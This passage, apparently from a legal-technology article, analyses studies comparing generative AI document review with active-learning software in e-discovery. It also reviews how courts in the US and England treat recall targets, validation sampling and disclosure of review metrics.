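In October 2026, Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the data, which Redgrave had shared with them. Robinson lists Jeremy Pickens as a third author of the version posted on October 12, but the paper now lists only the other two. All three have a stake in active learning. Cormack and Grossman developed the methods they compare with aiR. Pickens works for the legal services company Elevate, and its *Generative AI vs CAL® in eDiscovery* (2026) treats continuous active learning as part of the company's existing service.

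Their main objection is that the 88% and the 64% measure different tasks. In the managed review, a document counted as found only if the software selected it and a contract reviewer then accepted it, which they call *filtered* review. The AI's selections counted without any human check, which they call *unfiltered* review. They recalculated recall with the same last step for both tools.

| Who had the last word | Generative AI | Managed review's software |
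|---|---|---|
| Contract reviewers (filtered) | 59.5% | 64.4% |
| The software (unfiltered) | 88% | 97.2% |

The AI's lead disappears in both rows. The difference in the first row is three or four documents out of 73, which could easily be due to chance. Neither tool could score above about 66%, because the contract reviewers disagreed with the expert.

The second row is somewhat unfair to the AI because the active learning software reached 97.2% recall only by selecting 34,409 documents, or 76% of the collection. A random selection of that size would have reached 76% recall. If the software's selection had been produced without human review, its precision would have been about 9%, a third of the AI's. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that a review of this kind would probably be disproportionate, and that aiR beats the active learning software at some points on the gain curve. Their reanalysis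 therefore shows that the AI was not generally better than the managed review, but it does not show that the active learning software was better than the AI.

Keeling plays down the AI's low precision in the first row by saying that the extra documents would go to "potential human review". But the 88% recall and the 18 hours of lawyer time are for a process without that review. At the managed review team's pace of about 31 documents an hour, reading the roughly 10,100 documents the AI selected would take another 330 hours. If the same contract reviewers did it, recall would fall to about 60%. A party could keep more of the recall by using reviewers who agree more closely with the expert, but it would have to pay for them.

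Redgrave's closest thing to an answer is in its working paper, which predates the criticism. In a passage Robinson quotes, the paper describes the 64% figure as "not a property of the algorithm in isolation", because it reflects the combined effect of the contract reviewers, the vendor's quality checks and the calibration process. The two sides therefore agree about what the number measures. Redgrave nevertheless published an announcement headed "Redgrave LLP Study Finds Generative AI Outperforms TAR", a claim the study does not support. It has also left an analysis of manual review of the full collection for later work.

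### A model trained on 2,000 decisions

Cormack and Grossman also tested whether a cheaper method would have done as well. Their S-CAL method trains an ordinary machine-learning model on a weighted sample of 2,000 documents that the contract reviewers had already coded. The sample excluded the expert's 1,000 documents. They repeated the experiment 20 times because each run draws different documents.

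A computer takes less than an hour to convert the documents into numerical form, then about eight seconds on ordinary hardware to do the training and ranking. At their actual pace, contract reviewers would need about 65 hours to code 2,000 documents, compared with the 18 hours a lawyer spent on the AI's prompt. Contract reviewers cost less per hour, but both totals are small compared with the 1,123 hours the managed review took.

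When the software's label was final, the machine learning model performed about as well as aiR, the generative AI tool, at both of aiR's cut-offs. The model can also continue past 90% recall to 100%, though it then returns more irrelevant documents, whereas aiR stops at the more inclusive of its two cut-offs.

| Compared with the expert | Overlap |
|---|---|
| aiR, strict setting | 42% |
| S-CAL model, at its own estimate of the recall-precision crossover | 36% |
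| Contract reviewers | 32% |
| aiR, liberal setting (the source of the 88% recall) | 28% |

The generative AI tool therefore had the best agreement with the expert in the study, on the setting that Redgrave's headline did not use. Its lead over the S-CAL model could be due to chance, since there were only 73 responsive documents. The liberal setting has the worst overlap because it includes so many documents that the expert rejected. Neither ranking is enough to decide which result a party should prefer, because a high-recall setting can be the better choice when missing a document has serious consequences, even though it agrees less with the expert.

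Cormack and Grossman list the limits of the evidence, which comes from one legal matter, one contract team and one person's prompts. The documents are a small, non-random part of a collection of 1.4 million, and a language model's training data may already include a good deal about the opioid litigation because it has had so much press coverage. Redgrave keeps its prompts confidential, so nobody else can rerun the test. Relativity declined to say how much use a subscription includes or what extra use costs, so the researchers could not compare prices. One expert from the same firm as the prompt's author set the standard, and the two may have read the request in the same way.

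### How rare documents change the AI's precision

The two sides also disagree about why the AI's precision was so low. Keeling attributes it partly to low richness, since only 7.3% of the sample was responsive. Cormack and Grossman answer that the 2009 teams reached high precision on requests where less than 2% of the collection was responsive. On four such requests, 201 to 204, precision ranged from 69% to 91%. They add that if low richness is to blame and the full collection is less rich than the test set, the tool should do even worse on the full collection.

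In the sample, the AI marked as responsive 88% of the responsive documents and about 160 of the 927 non-responsive ones, or 17%. If those two rates stayed the same, its precision would depend heavily on richness, the share of documents that are responsive.

| Richness | Precision at the same error rates |
|---|---|
| 2% (the invented collection) | 9% |
| 7.3% (the opioid sample) | 29% |
| 25% | 63% |
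| 50% | 84% |

In the hypothetical collection of 1,000,000 documents, the tool would select about 187,000, including 17,500 of the 20,000 responsive ones. The real result would probably be better, because a larger collection with lower richness contains more obviously irrelevant documents. The 2009 results show that precision can be high even when richness is low, if the system accepts far fewer than 17% of the irrelevant documents, though the questions in 2009 were probably easier than Redgrave's legal test.

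### Other results for generative AI

Generative AI review began with models much older than today's. *Beyond the Bar*, which describes itself as the first study of its kind, used GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo to review documents in a live legal matter. It prompted the models with the written protocol that lawyers already prepare for human reviewers. Relativity and Redgrave Data ran the evaluation on early versions of aiR.

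A later test of aiR produced much better figures than the opioid study. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues worked with a client and a discovery vendor to compare the tool's labels with human reviewers' coding of 1,600 documents from one of the client's past legal matters. An advance excerpt from 2026 gave overall recall of 89% and precision of 85%, though results varied by document type. The abstract of the published article gives 83.9% recall and 84.7% precision.

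These figures do not necessarily mean that the tool worked better. The opioid study's error rates would give a precision of 84% if half of the documents were responsive. The human reviewers' coding was also the standard, so a responsive document that the tool found but the reviewers had missed counted as the tool's mistake. The two studies are hard to compare without knowing what share of the 1,600 documents was responsive and how accurately the reviewers had coded them.

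Vendors report even higher numbers. Syllo, whose AI system reviews documents in several steps, announced average estimated recall of 97.8% and precision of 79.7% over its ten most recent responsiveness reviews. These figures imply an overlap of about 78% with the decisions of whoever judged the samples. That is near the top of the 60% to 81% range for the Virginia archivist's overlap with his own earlier decisions. Such close agreement would be surprising from an independent lawyer, but it is possible if the person judging the samples helped instruct the system or saw its answers.

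According to a post on Relativity's site, elusion rates "proved" that aiR had found 99.5% of the relevant documents in a Cayman Islands dispute. The managed review in the opioid study scored 100% on an elusion test.

### Beyond yes-or-no labels

All of these scores measure how well documents were sorted into categories. Cameron's main criticism is that the opioid study didn't test summaries, chronologies, privilege-log entries or accounts of the facts, which the same software can write and lawyers already use in live cases. He therefore accepts that AI can be better *at* technology-assisted review than some existing workflows, but rejects the claim that it is better *than* technology-assisted review. Narrower categories can also change the result. In the study of 1,600 documents, the tool performed less consistently when assigning documents to particular issues in the case.

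Recall can be measured for responsiveness because a lawyer can read a sampled document and decide whether its label was right, and a statistician can count the results. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which calls discovery the one narrow area of legal AI with a body of evidence behind it, gives three reasons why generated text is harder to measure this way. Checking a summary can take as much work as writing one. Each generated document is unique, so there is no stable set of right answers to sample against. An error rate may also be the wrong standard, because inventing a citation in a court filing is a different kind of failure from missing 5% of the documents.

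Citations to the source documents only partly help. Cameron repeats Grossman's point that a citation shows the tool looked at the right document, but the tool may still have misinterpreted it.

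## What level of recall do the rules and the courts require?

No federal rule sets a minimum level of recall, and no court has set one for cases in general. Lawyers still often treat 75% or 80% as a pass mark, a custom that grew out of proposals and agreements in earlier cases. A figure binds a producing party only if the party has agreed to it or a judge has ordered it in that case.

Professional bodies have not supplied a number either. Grossman and Cormack observed in their 2020 chapter that no organisation had taken on setting standards for technology-assisted review. EDRM published guidelines in 2019, but according to LexBlog's *EDRM's TAR Guidelines* (2019), they recognise no objectively acceptable recall rate. Under the guidelines, a party should instead consider how much the result could improve with further review, what that review would cost, and how valuable the additional documents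 would be.

### What the lawyer's signature certifies

A lawyer who signs a response to a document request certifies that it follows a reasonable inquiry. The rule-makers' 1983 note on this duty, reprinted in Schieneman and Gricks (2013), *The Implications of Rule 26(g) on the Use of Technology-Assisted Review*, sets an objective test: the lawyer's investigation and conclusions must be reasonable under the circumstances. A lawyer may, when appropriate, rely on what the client and other lawyers in the case report, and the judge looks at all the facts. In a 2012 dispute between S2 Automation and Micron Technology, a federal court in New Mexico listed some of the relevant circumstances, none of them statistical, including the complexity of the issues, the number and location of the documents, and the time available.

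Some lawyers and judges have read the rule more strictly. The blog eDiscovery Science (2016) takes it to require certification that a production is "complete and correct", and argues that recall corresponds directly to this duty because it measures completeness. In 2009, a federal court in Wisconsin applied the same words to discovery responses.

The plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* relied on this reading in 2012. They objected that by accepting the defendant's software, Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck had excused its lawyers from certifying that their production was complete. Peck replied that the words "complete and correct" apply only to initial disclosures, and that responses to an opponent's requests fall under the clause that incorporates proportionality. He added that in a case with over three million emails, no lawyer could honestly certify that a production was complete, whatever search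 method was used. His reading fits the text of the rule, and Schieneman and Gricks call it the more widely accepted one.

Courts can still penalize an inadequate search. In 2008, a court ordered Qualcomm to pay $8.5 million for failing to search its electronic files adequately. It also sanctioned six of the company's lawyers, but later lifted those sanctions.

### Where 75% came from

An early and influential use of 75% recall came in *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation*, a Virginia state case. Three aircraft hangars at the Dulles Jet Center had collapsed in a snowstorm in February 2010, and the parties were suing over who was responsible. The Landow companies had about 250 gigabytes of files to search, which they thought could contain more than two million documents. Their opponents would not agree to predictive coding, so Landow asked the court to approve it.

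Landow Aviation's *Memorandum in Support of Motion for Protective Order*, filed in April 2012, compared three methods. Reading every document would take 20,000 hours, cost $2 million and find about 60% of the relevant ones. Keyword searches would probably find 20%, and software at least 75%, at a fraction of the cost. The lawyers proposed 75% as an acceptable level of recall because, they wrote, "recall for linear review averages only 59.3%." Landow would sample the documents that the software selected and those it rejected, let its opponents check most of the sampled documents, and continue the search if estimated recall fell below 75%.

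The 59.3% average for people came from the 2009 TREC experiments, in which software-assisted teams averaged 76.7%. Landow's proposed 75% was therefore well above the average for people and just below the average for software. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's 1985 study had also asked for 75%, but Landow did not give that as its reason. The TREC averages came from five requests about one company's email, which is a thin basis for a general standard.

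The comparison also mixed two kinds of recall. The 59.3% was the recall of finished reviews, after people had decided which documents were responsive. Landow's 75% applied to the documents the software would pass on to lawyers, who would then review them for responsiveness and privilege. If those lawyers recognised 70% of the responsive documents they received, the final production would include about 53% of all responsive documents, less than the manual average Landow was promising to beat.

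Judge James Chamblin granted the motion on April 23, 2012, in a one-paragraph order quoted in eDiscovery Law's *Virginia State Court Judge Allows Defendants to Use Predictive Coding*. The order permitted predictive coding but did not adopt 75% or any other recall figure. Above the Law's *Virginia Judge Orders Predictive Coding Despite Plaintiff Objections* (2012) reported that the order allowed 60 days for processing and 60 more for production, and that the receiving parties could still challenge the completeness of the result. Schieneman and Gricks write that the court "accepted the proposed standard" of 75%, which goes further than the order. Gricks was a partner at the law firm that represented Landow Aviation.

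Verga's *Reported Results in Global Aerospace* identifies the case as the first with results on the record, and the first in which a judge approved the technology over the requesting parties' objections. According to CloudNine's *Is 31,000 Missed Relevant Documents an Acceptable Outcome?*, Landow's lawyers coded 5,000 of the 1.3 million documents to train the software. It missed an estimated 31,000 relevant documents, compared with 62,000 for manual review. The 62,000 appears to be a projection, since Landow had avoided a manual review. If it is based on recall of about 60%, the collection held roughly 150,000 relevant documents and the software found about 80% of them.

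### Reasonable, not perfect

Landow set its number before the software had processed anything. In *Da Silva Moore*, decided two months earlier, the defendant had also wanted to set a stopping point in advance, as a number of documents to produce. Peck refused to approve it, saying the cut-off would not work if it left "a tremendous number of highly responsive documents" unproduced. He considered cost, but only together with the search results and the amount at stake in the lawsuit.

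A recall percentage set in advance has the same weakness, because the relevant documents missed at 75% recall may be near-duplicates in one case and the most revealing emails in another. An early target still lets a producing party plan its budget, and the parties can keep that advantage by treating the target as provisional.

Peck approved the defendant's general method. The Sedona Conference's *TAR Case Law Primer, Second Edition* (2023), a legal research institute's survey of court decisions, lists his reasons: the parties had agreed to use software, there was a large volume of email, software was superior to manual review and keyword searches, the review had to be proportionate, and the defendant had been open about its process. He set no minimum recall, and noted that the rules "do not require perfection".

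Peck returned to this point in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), where two mining companies had agreed to filter their documents by keyword before using review software. Filtering first usually lowers end-to-end recall. Peck wrote that this should not happen in a perfect world, but he felt bound by the parties' agreement. He held that the standard was what was "reasonable and proportional under the circumstances", not perfection or best practice. A party can therefore meet its obligations with a method that it expects to miss more relevant documents than the best available one.

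In *FHFA v. HSBC* (2014), a federal housing regulator's suit against banks over mortgage securities, Judge Denise Cote called document production in such a case "a herculean undertaking" and said that nobody should expect perfection. In the passage that Ahmadia and colleagues quote, she expected a diligent, good-faith commitment to produce the responsive documents found by following the protocol that the parties agreed on or a court ordered. Under that approach, a party that searches with an agreed list of keywords has largely met that commitment even if the list finds only half of the responsive documents. A requesting party that wants high recall should therefore press for it while negotiating the protocol.

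### How judges use a reported figure

Recall figures have featured in several disputes, but the outcomes do not follow a simple pattern.

| Case | Recall | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Biomet* (2013) | At most about 61%, by commentators' calculation | The defendant did not have to search again |
| *Domestic Airline Travel* (2018) | 97.4% | The plaintiffs got six more months because precision was only 16.7% |
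| *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems* (2020) | 85% | The defendant did not have to review more documents |
| *Diisocyanates* (2022) | 74% to 89% | The results were reasonable, but some defendants had to continue reviewing |

*Biomet* concerned hip implants. The defendant used keywords to reduce 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million, removed duplicates, and applied predictive coding to the remaining 2.5 million. The plaintiffs wanted it to start again and apply predictive coding to all the documents. The judge never calculated recall. He concluded from the defendant's samples that a new search would find "a comparatively modest number" of additional documents. It would have cost a million dollars or more, and he decided that the likely benefit did not justify this, even in a large case with hundreds of plaintiffs.

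Schieneman and Gricks calculated recall from the same samples. About 1.92% of the whole collection, or 374,400 documents, was relevant. Among the 15.6 million documents that the keywords had excluded, about 0.94%, or 146,640, were relevant. The keywords had therefore found at most 60.8% of the relevant documents. Grossman and Cormack point out that this is recall for the search terms alone, so recall for the whole review must have been much lower. If the software and the reviewers had each found 85% of the relevant documents that reached them, overall recall would have been about 44%.

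These figures are uncertain. If both sample estimates were at the ends of their margins of error, keyword recall could have been as low as 22% or as high as 82%. Another sample suggested that the filtered set contained over 410,000 relevant documents, more than the estimate for the entire collection. Even so, *Biomet* shows that a judge may settle a proportionality dispute based on the number of missed documents and the cost of finding them, without deciding whether recall was adequate.

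In *Lawson*, the defendant's first software review reached 68.5% recall, and the plaintiff insisted on 75% to 85%. The defendant agreed to 80% and had reached 85% when it stopped. The plaintiff then asked the court to order a second-level review of 1,850 more documents that might be responsive. The court refused. Only 3.3% of the 322,000 documents had turned out to be responsive, the process had cost $600,000, and the request amounted to a demand for 100% recall. The plaintiff later had to pay the defendant's costs for the software review. The court described 85% as reasonable and typical for such reviews but did not have to decide whether a lower figure would have been enough.

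*Diisocyanates*, an antitrust case over chemicals used to make polyurethane, shows most clearly that reaching an accepted level of recall may not be enough to end a review. The parties had told the special master that recall of 70% to 80% was generally acceptable, and the defendants' results met or exceeded that range. He still examined the relevant documents that sampling showed the defendants had missed. Most resembled documents the defendants had already found, so on their own they gave little reason to continue. But 19% of the documents in one defendant's last review batch were relevant, as were 15% in another's. The special master told the defendants to continue at least until the relevant share of a batch fell to 10% and the documents they were finding were no longer valuable enough to justify the work.

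He also wrote that recall alone is "of limited utility" for judging a search for rare documents. But EDRM's *FOMO and eDiscovery* (2019), written from the producing party's perspective, argues that when a well-trained model reaches 80% recall, the review is very unlikely to have missed any important fact. That is plausible if several documents record the fact. If three do, and the review has an independent 80% chance of finding each, it will miss all three less than 1% of the time. But the fact may appear in only one email, or the software may miss all three documents for the same reason, such as an unusual word for the leak.

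Judges in these cases treated a recall figure as evidence of whether the process had worked, and weighed it alongside cost and the likely value of the missing documents. The order in *Broiler Chicken* takes the same approach to its recall range of 70% to 80%. In 2024, in litigation over sexual assaults on passengers, a California federal court ordered Uber to disclose its recall and richness but declined to specify a percentage for either.

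A recall figure has more force when a party has agreed to it. In the airline case, United had agreed to at least 75% recall, so stopping at 70% would have broken its protocol, even if a judge might have considered 70% reasonable without the agreement.

### Does Rule 26(g) require a recall estimate?

Schieneman and Gricks argue that a lawyer who uses software needs a recall estimate before signing a discovery response. They say software lets lawyers calculate how much relevant material a party is knowingly leaving unproduced, which they could previously ignore. They divide Rule 26(g) into a duty to make a reasonable search and a duty to make a reasonable inquiry into whether the search worked. When software is used, they say, the inquiry must include statistical validation, and recall is "critical" because it measures how much of the relevant material the other side will receive. They connect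 precision to the ban on responses made for an improper purpose, since a party might try to bury its opponent in irrelevant documents.

They consider recall sufficient when the cost of retrieving more documents exceeds the benefit, not when it reaches a percentage set for all cases. In their view, the producing party must prove that the cost exceeds the benefit. They also think the effort spent measuring recall should be proportionate. To estimate recall within two percentage points at 99% confidence, a party would need a sample of 4,159 relevant documents. If only 1% of the collection were relevant, it would have to read nearly 420,000 documents to find them.

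As an alternative that requires less reading, they recommend sampling the production and the discard set separately when richness is low. But the estimate is less precise than they suggest. In the invented collection, a sample of that kind gave an interval 24 points wide.

Grossman and Cormack replied the following year in *Comments on "The Implications of Rule 26(g)"* (2014). Tredennick and Noel, in *Comparing Active Learning to Random Sampling*, say the reply was partly aimed at the claim that Rule 26(g) imposes "unique obligations" on parties that use software. Grossman and Cormack feared that lawyers would adopt the proposed steps as standards, making software reviews slower and more expensive. They preferred to judge a review by evidence about the whole process: earlier scientific tests of the method, whether qualified people applied it properly, and a proportionate sample at the end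 as confirmation. This approach favours methods with a strong record in published tests, including Grossman and Cormack's own method.

Roitblat, who conducted the Verizon study with Kershaw and Oot, objected that a method's success in the laboratory may not show how well it worked in a particular case. The opioid study supports his objection, because contract reviewers caused nearly all the losses in its managed review, which laboratory tests of the software could not have revealed.

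The rule requires only a reasonable inquiry, and the 1983 note allows lawyers to rely on several kinds of information. It is hard to see why a sample with a margin of error of ten points or more should outweigh everything else a lawyer knows about the review. Schieneman and Gricks argue more convincingly that a lawyer should at least take a sample. The special master in *Diisocyanates* agreed with them on this point in 2021, holding that because the software is complex, a party must validate its results before its lawyer can certify them.

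Ahmadia and colleagues return to the question in their 2026 article, where they call it a "common misconception" that a review is complete when recall reaches 75% or 80%. They give three reasons:

- Targets should vary with the needs of the case, so a patent case about core technical documents may justify a different target from a routine employment dispute.
- Recall does not capture the whole quality of a review. One with 95% recall and 10% precision selects nine irrelevant documents for each responsive one.
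- Recall is hard to measure.

One proposal is for the parties to agree on a stopping criterion that combines the accuracy figures with a close look at the discarded documents. If reviewers find patterns of missed material, that indicates a problem even if the figures are good.

The first reason follows from the proportionality rule and is enough to rule out a universal threshold. The third is weaker, because uncertainty about recall may be a reason to demand a larger sample or a higher estimate rather than to do without a target. Ahmadia and colleagues advise legal teams to choose recall and precision targets for each case before the review begins, so their disagreement with Schieneman and Gricks is smaller than it looks. A flexible standard suits Relativity's customers when they are producing documents, but a requesting party can also use it to argue that 80% is too low.

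### Must software meet a higher standard than people?

Landow's lawyers complained in 2012 that they were offering far more proof than anyone had expected of older methods. They wrote that nobody had suggested a party should sample the documents its first-pass reviewers had rejected. Parties did not usually check the documents a keyword search had failed to retrieve either, although these might include 80% of the relevant ones. Bauer (2018) likewise observes that courts wanted statistics on software review after long deferring to lawyers on manual review.

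Peck accepted the objection in his first *Rio Tinto* opinion, which CounselStack's *Opinion & Order* reproduces. He thought it inappropriate to hold software to a higher standard than keywords or manual review, because parties might avoid software if they expected arguing about it to cost more than it saved.

One explanation for the difference, from Schieneman and Gricks, is that disputes over manual review and keywords usually concerned whether a party had collected documents from enough people and places. Ahmadia and colleagues add that lawyers trusted manual review because they had all done it, but could not see how the software reached its decisions. However, the overconfident lawyers in the 1985 study showed that familiarity is a poor reason to trust a method.

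Judges have not treated keyword searches and software entirely differently. By 2007 they were already telling parties to test their keywords, although they did not ask for recall figures. Some judges have also required little testing of software searches. In 2014, a California federal court ruled that the party requesting documents from Los Angeles would have to share the cost if it wanted the city to validate its software search.

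Courts have since extended sampling to keyword searches. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018), an Illinois federal court ordered the defendants to sample the documents that their search terms had not matched, and saw no reason to limit such sampling to reviews done by software. The *Broiler Chicken* protocol also applies to manual reviews. These decisions remove the double standard by requiring tests of the older methods too. That is better than testing no method at all, because in some experiments keywords and human reviewers have both missed most of the responsive documents.

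Human reviewers' decisions still often go untested. In *Diisocyanates*, the special master did not require the defendants to recheck a sample of the documents that their reviewers had already read. He acknowledged that omitting this check might produce higher recall estimates, but found the omission reasonable, partly because the defendants had comfortably exceeded the lower end of the accepted range. That reasoning is somewhat circular, since the estimates might have been lower if the defendants had checked their reviewers' work.

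### England and Wales

English courts have not set a minimum recall either. In *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property* (2016), the first English judgment to approve predictive coding, the parties had agreed to use it on more than three million documents. Master Matthews approved it partly because a manual search would have cost several million pounds and there was no evidence that the software would be less accurate. Practice Direction 57AD, which has governed disclosure in the Business and Property Courts since October 2022, limits searches to what is reasonable and proportionate. The parties must discuss whether to use technology-assisted review, and should explain a decision against it, particularly if they have more than 50,000 documents to review. A party must also disclose any unprivileged document it knows is adverse to its case, even if its search had high recall.

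## Who must disclose the numbers, and what must a challenger show?

Nobody outside the producing party can calculate the recall of its review, because the requesting party never sees the discard set. In the invented case, the requesting party would receive the same 16,000 responsive documents whether the collection held 20,000 of them or 40,000, so it could not tell whether recall was 80% or 40%. Requesting parties therefore ask for the recall estimate, the elusion rate and the sample counts behind them, and producing parties often refuse.

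Courts decide these disputes under two competing principles. The Sedona Conference's sixth principle is that the party searching its own files is best placed to choose the method. That party knows its systems and its employees' habits, and it pays for the search. But it must also make a reasonable inquiry, and if only it can see the results, its opponent has to trust that the search worked.

James Francis, a retired judge who served as special master in *Diisocyanates*, wrote in *Report and Recommendation* (2021) that a court should defer to the producing party's method only if the method is reasonable, and that a reasonable software search includes checking the result. A New Jersey special master had taken a similar approach in the Mercedes-Benz emissions litigation in 2020. According to the law firm Sidley, he refused to make a party use technology-assisted review but still required transparent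 validation.

Validating a review and disclosing the results are separate duties, and a court can impose one without the other. Most disputes are about disclosure.

### Discovery on discovery

Lawyers call a demand to inspect the other side's search *discovery on discovery*. Judges dislike it because Rule 26(b)(1) allows discovery of matter relevant to a claim or defence, and an elusion rate has no bearing on whether a company fixed prices. Such discovery also costs money and can add a second dispute over the search itself. In *Taylor v. Google* (2024), a federal court in the Northern District of California called it "rarely proportional to the needs of a case". A party can obtain it there by showing a specific deficiency in the other side's production, but "mere speculation" is not enough.

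These objections don't apply equally to every such demand. Questioning an opponent's discovery staff under oath could take days, while disclosing a recall estimate the opponent has already calculated takes minutes. The burden objection is therefore strong against the first demand and weak against the second, though both are equally remote from the merits of the case.

The table compares seven rulings.

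| Case | What the requesting party wanted | What it had shown | What the court ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *City of Rockford* (2018) | A random sample of documents that matched no keyword | No gap in the production | The sample, and production of any responsive documents in it |
| *Diisocyanates* (2021) | Its own search terms and validation method | Flaws in the defendants' plan | The defendants could keep their own methods but had to disclose recall and how they calculated it |
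| *Deal Genius* (2023) | 18 documents from a new search of the discard set | An earlier search there had found 28 relevant documents | Production of the 18 |
| *Uber* passenger litigation (2024) | Recall, the counts behind it, and access to the validation sample | No gap in the production | Nearly all of it |
| *Insulin Pricing* (2025) | Validation on a sample of all the documents | No gap in the production | The *Broiler Chicken* method |
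| *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (2026) | Elusion estimates, an error rate and the number of reviewers | The size of the review population | No disclosure |
| *FTC v. Uber* (2026) | A sample of rejected training documents, and 85% recall | An unexpectedly small production | 300 training documents, but no change to the recall target |

In *City of Rockford*, *Diisocyanates*, the passenger litigation and *Insulin Pricing*, the courts were still deciding how the search would work. All four ordered some form of validation or disclosure without first making the requesting party prove that documents were missing.

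### Rulings that set the terms in advance

*City of Rockford* concerned the price of Acthar, a drug for infants with a rare seizure disorder. The parties had agreed to search by keyword but disagreed about what should happen after the production. Mallinckrodt proposed that they talk again if the plaintiffs "reasonably believe[d]" that certain categories of documents were missing, which is close to the specific-deficiency rule. The plaintiffs wanted a random sample of about 2,400 of the documents the keywords had not matched, enough for 95% confidence and a two-point margin of error.

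Magistrate Judge Iain Johnston of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois chose the sample in his *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (2018). He wrote that a keyword search always misses something and that a party learns how much by sampling. Mallinckrodt complained of the expense but offered no evidence of it, and it had ample resources. It also held most of the relevant information, and the possible damages were enormous. If the sample turned up responsive documents, any further search would need its own proportionality analysis, and he might consider making the plaintiffs share the cost.

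The order gave the plaintiffs the missed documents but did not require Mallinckrodt to calculate recall. The documents can be more useful than a recall figure. In the invented case, a sample of that size from the discard set would contain about ten responsive documents, and the plaintiffs could judge whether those ten added anything to what they already had.

In *Diisocyanates*, the defendants had collected more than 10 million documents. They planned to filter them with search terms, review them with continuous active learning until estimated recall reached 70%, and then run an elusion test on the unread remainder. Francis found the plan unreasonable because the test did not cover the documents that the search terms had removed. He also faulted the defendants for not using their software to find out what further review would yield.

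But he did not impose the plaintiffs' plan either. It called for a blind sample of 5,000 documents, including 1,500 that the search terms had excluded and 1,500 that reviewers had rejected. He thought that measuring reviewers' mistakes went beyond what the law required. The defendants then offered to validate the search terms and the software together, and the court told them to proceed. *Report and Recommendation* (Francis, 2022) recounts that when the defendants thought they had finished, they had to give the plaintiffs the recall rate, "all calculations used to derive that rate" and the relevant documents from the last two batches. The defendants had argued that under this arrangement they bore the risk of choosing overly narrow search terms.

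The passenger litigation against Uber went further. Uber wanted to decide for itself whether its validation results justified more review, and complained that the plaintiffs' plan demanded excessive transparency. Douglas Forrest was the plaintiffs' expert and Maura Grossman was Uber's. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 9* (2024) adopted most of the plaintiffs' terms:

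- Uber had to disclose its recall and richness, along with the quantities used to calculate them.
- The plaintiffs' reviewers could judge every unprivileged document in the validation sample, including those that Uber considered non-responsive, without seeing Uber's decisions. The parties would log their disagreements and take any they couldn't resolve to the court.
- Uber had to produce the responsive, unprivileged documents in the sample. It also had to report how many sampled documents its reviewers had accepted, rejected or never read, and how many in each group turned out to be responsive.
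- Uber had to validate its search terms by comparable methods, and the parties had to discuss how to establish an appropriate level of end-to-end recall.

The plaintiffs' access to non-responsive documents is unusual. It let them check whether Uber had read their requests too narrowly, a check the *Broiler Chicken* protocol does not allow.

The plaintiffs did not get everything they wanted. The court let Uber apply search terms before the software, and refused to give the plaintiffs a role in training it because continuous active learning needs no preliminary training set. It added that recall below 80%, or even below 70%, would not necessarily make the review inadequate. The court also struck out Uber's proposed recital of the Sedona principle and the plaintiffs' proposed promise of reasonable transparency, leaving the parties with the specific duties.

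The Rockford and Uber orders describe Rule 26(g) as requiring a lawyer to certify a complete production, a reading Judge Peck rejected in *Da Silva Moore*. The orders don't depend on that reading, though, because a sample is also a sensible part of a reasonable inquiry.

In the *Insulin Pricing* litigation, Express Scripts, a company that manages prescription-drug benefits, planned to use continuous active learning. It had agreed to validate the review, disclose certain metrics and hand over the responsive documents in its validation sample, but it wanted to leave documents that had gone through quality-control review out of the validation. Magistrate Judge Rukhsanah Singh was concerned that this could produce "opaque and potentially unreliable" results, and ordered the company to follow *Broiler Chicken* and sample the full set of documents under review.

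Express Scripts won most of the other points, according to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025). Judge Singh declined to set a stopping point in advance and accepted the company's commitment to aim for recall of 70% or higher. The company also did not yet have to reveal which group each sampled document came from, because the review had not begun. Without that information, the plaintiffs could not tell whether reviewers had rejected a missed document or never seen it.

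### *Schulte v. LinkedIn*

The plaintiffs in *Schulte*, subscribers to LinkedIn's paid Premium service, allege that the company monopolised its market and overcharged them. Paragraph 5(a) of the case's order on electronic documents, which the parties negotiated in 2023, required a party to disclose whether it intended to use technology-assisted review to filter out non-responsive documents.

On May 15, 2026, LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs 25 search strings. It said it would run these first and then use Relativity's generative AI tool, aiR, on the 204,444 documents that matched. When the plaintiffs asked for more detail, LinkedIn disclosed that it had used no training set and that aiR would make the final responsiveness decisions. People would check samples from each category of the tool's answers.

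The plaintiffs asked Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler to bar the search strings and to make LinkedIn run aiR on all the files of 19 custodians (the people whose files the company was searching). They also asked her to make LinkedIn disclose aiR's elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking its work. She denied all three requests in an order signed on June 30 and filed on July 1.

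She noted that the plaintiffs had never argued that any of the 25 search strings was too narrow, and had raised no concerns when LinkedIn disclosed them. Earlier decisions, including *Biomet*, had accepted keyword filtering before software review. Removing the filter would also be expensive. Two custodians' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, and all 19 custodians' files would have put several terabytes through the tool, adding costs for processing, hosting and human review. She told the parties to discuss the strings within 21 days and allowed the plaintiffs to come back if they wanted specific changes.

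She gave two reasons for denying the request for the metrics, which eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes at length. First, LinkedIn had already complied with paragraph 5(a), because aiR was "a form of Technology Assisted Review" and the company had disclosed it and answered questions. Second, *Taylor* required the plaintiffs to identify a specific deficiency, and they pointed only to the size of the target population, which "alone does not warrant the requested discovery on discovery."

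She was right about the population figure. A set of 204,444 documents could hold nearly all of LinkedIn's responsive documents or a small fraction of them, depending on how many responsive documents the strings excluded. The plaintiffs' request was also poorly targeted, because an elusion estimate for aiR, combined with the number of documents produced, would have helped them estimate recall for the AI stage but left out the terabytes that never reached the tool. Francis had rejected the original *Diisocyanates* plan for the same omission, but the plaintiffs in *Schulte* asked Judge Beeler to forbid the filter rather than have LinkedIn sample the documents it removed. A sample like Rockford's would have been a much smaller request, requiring about 48 hours of reading.

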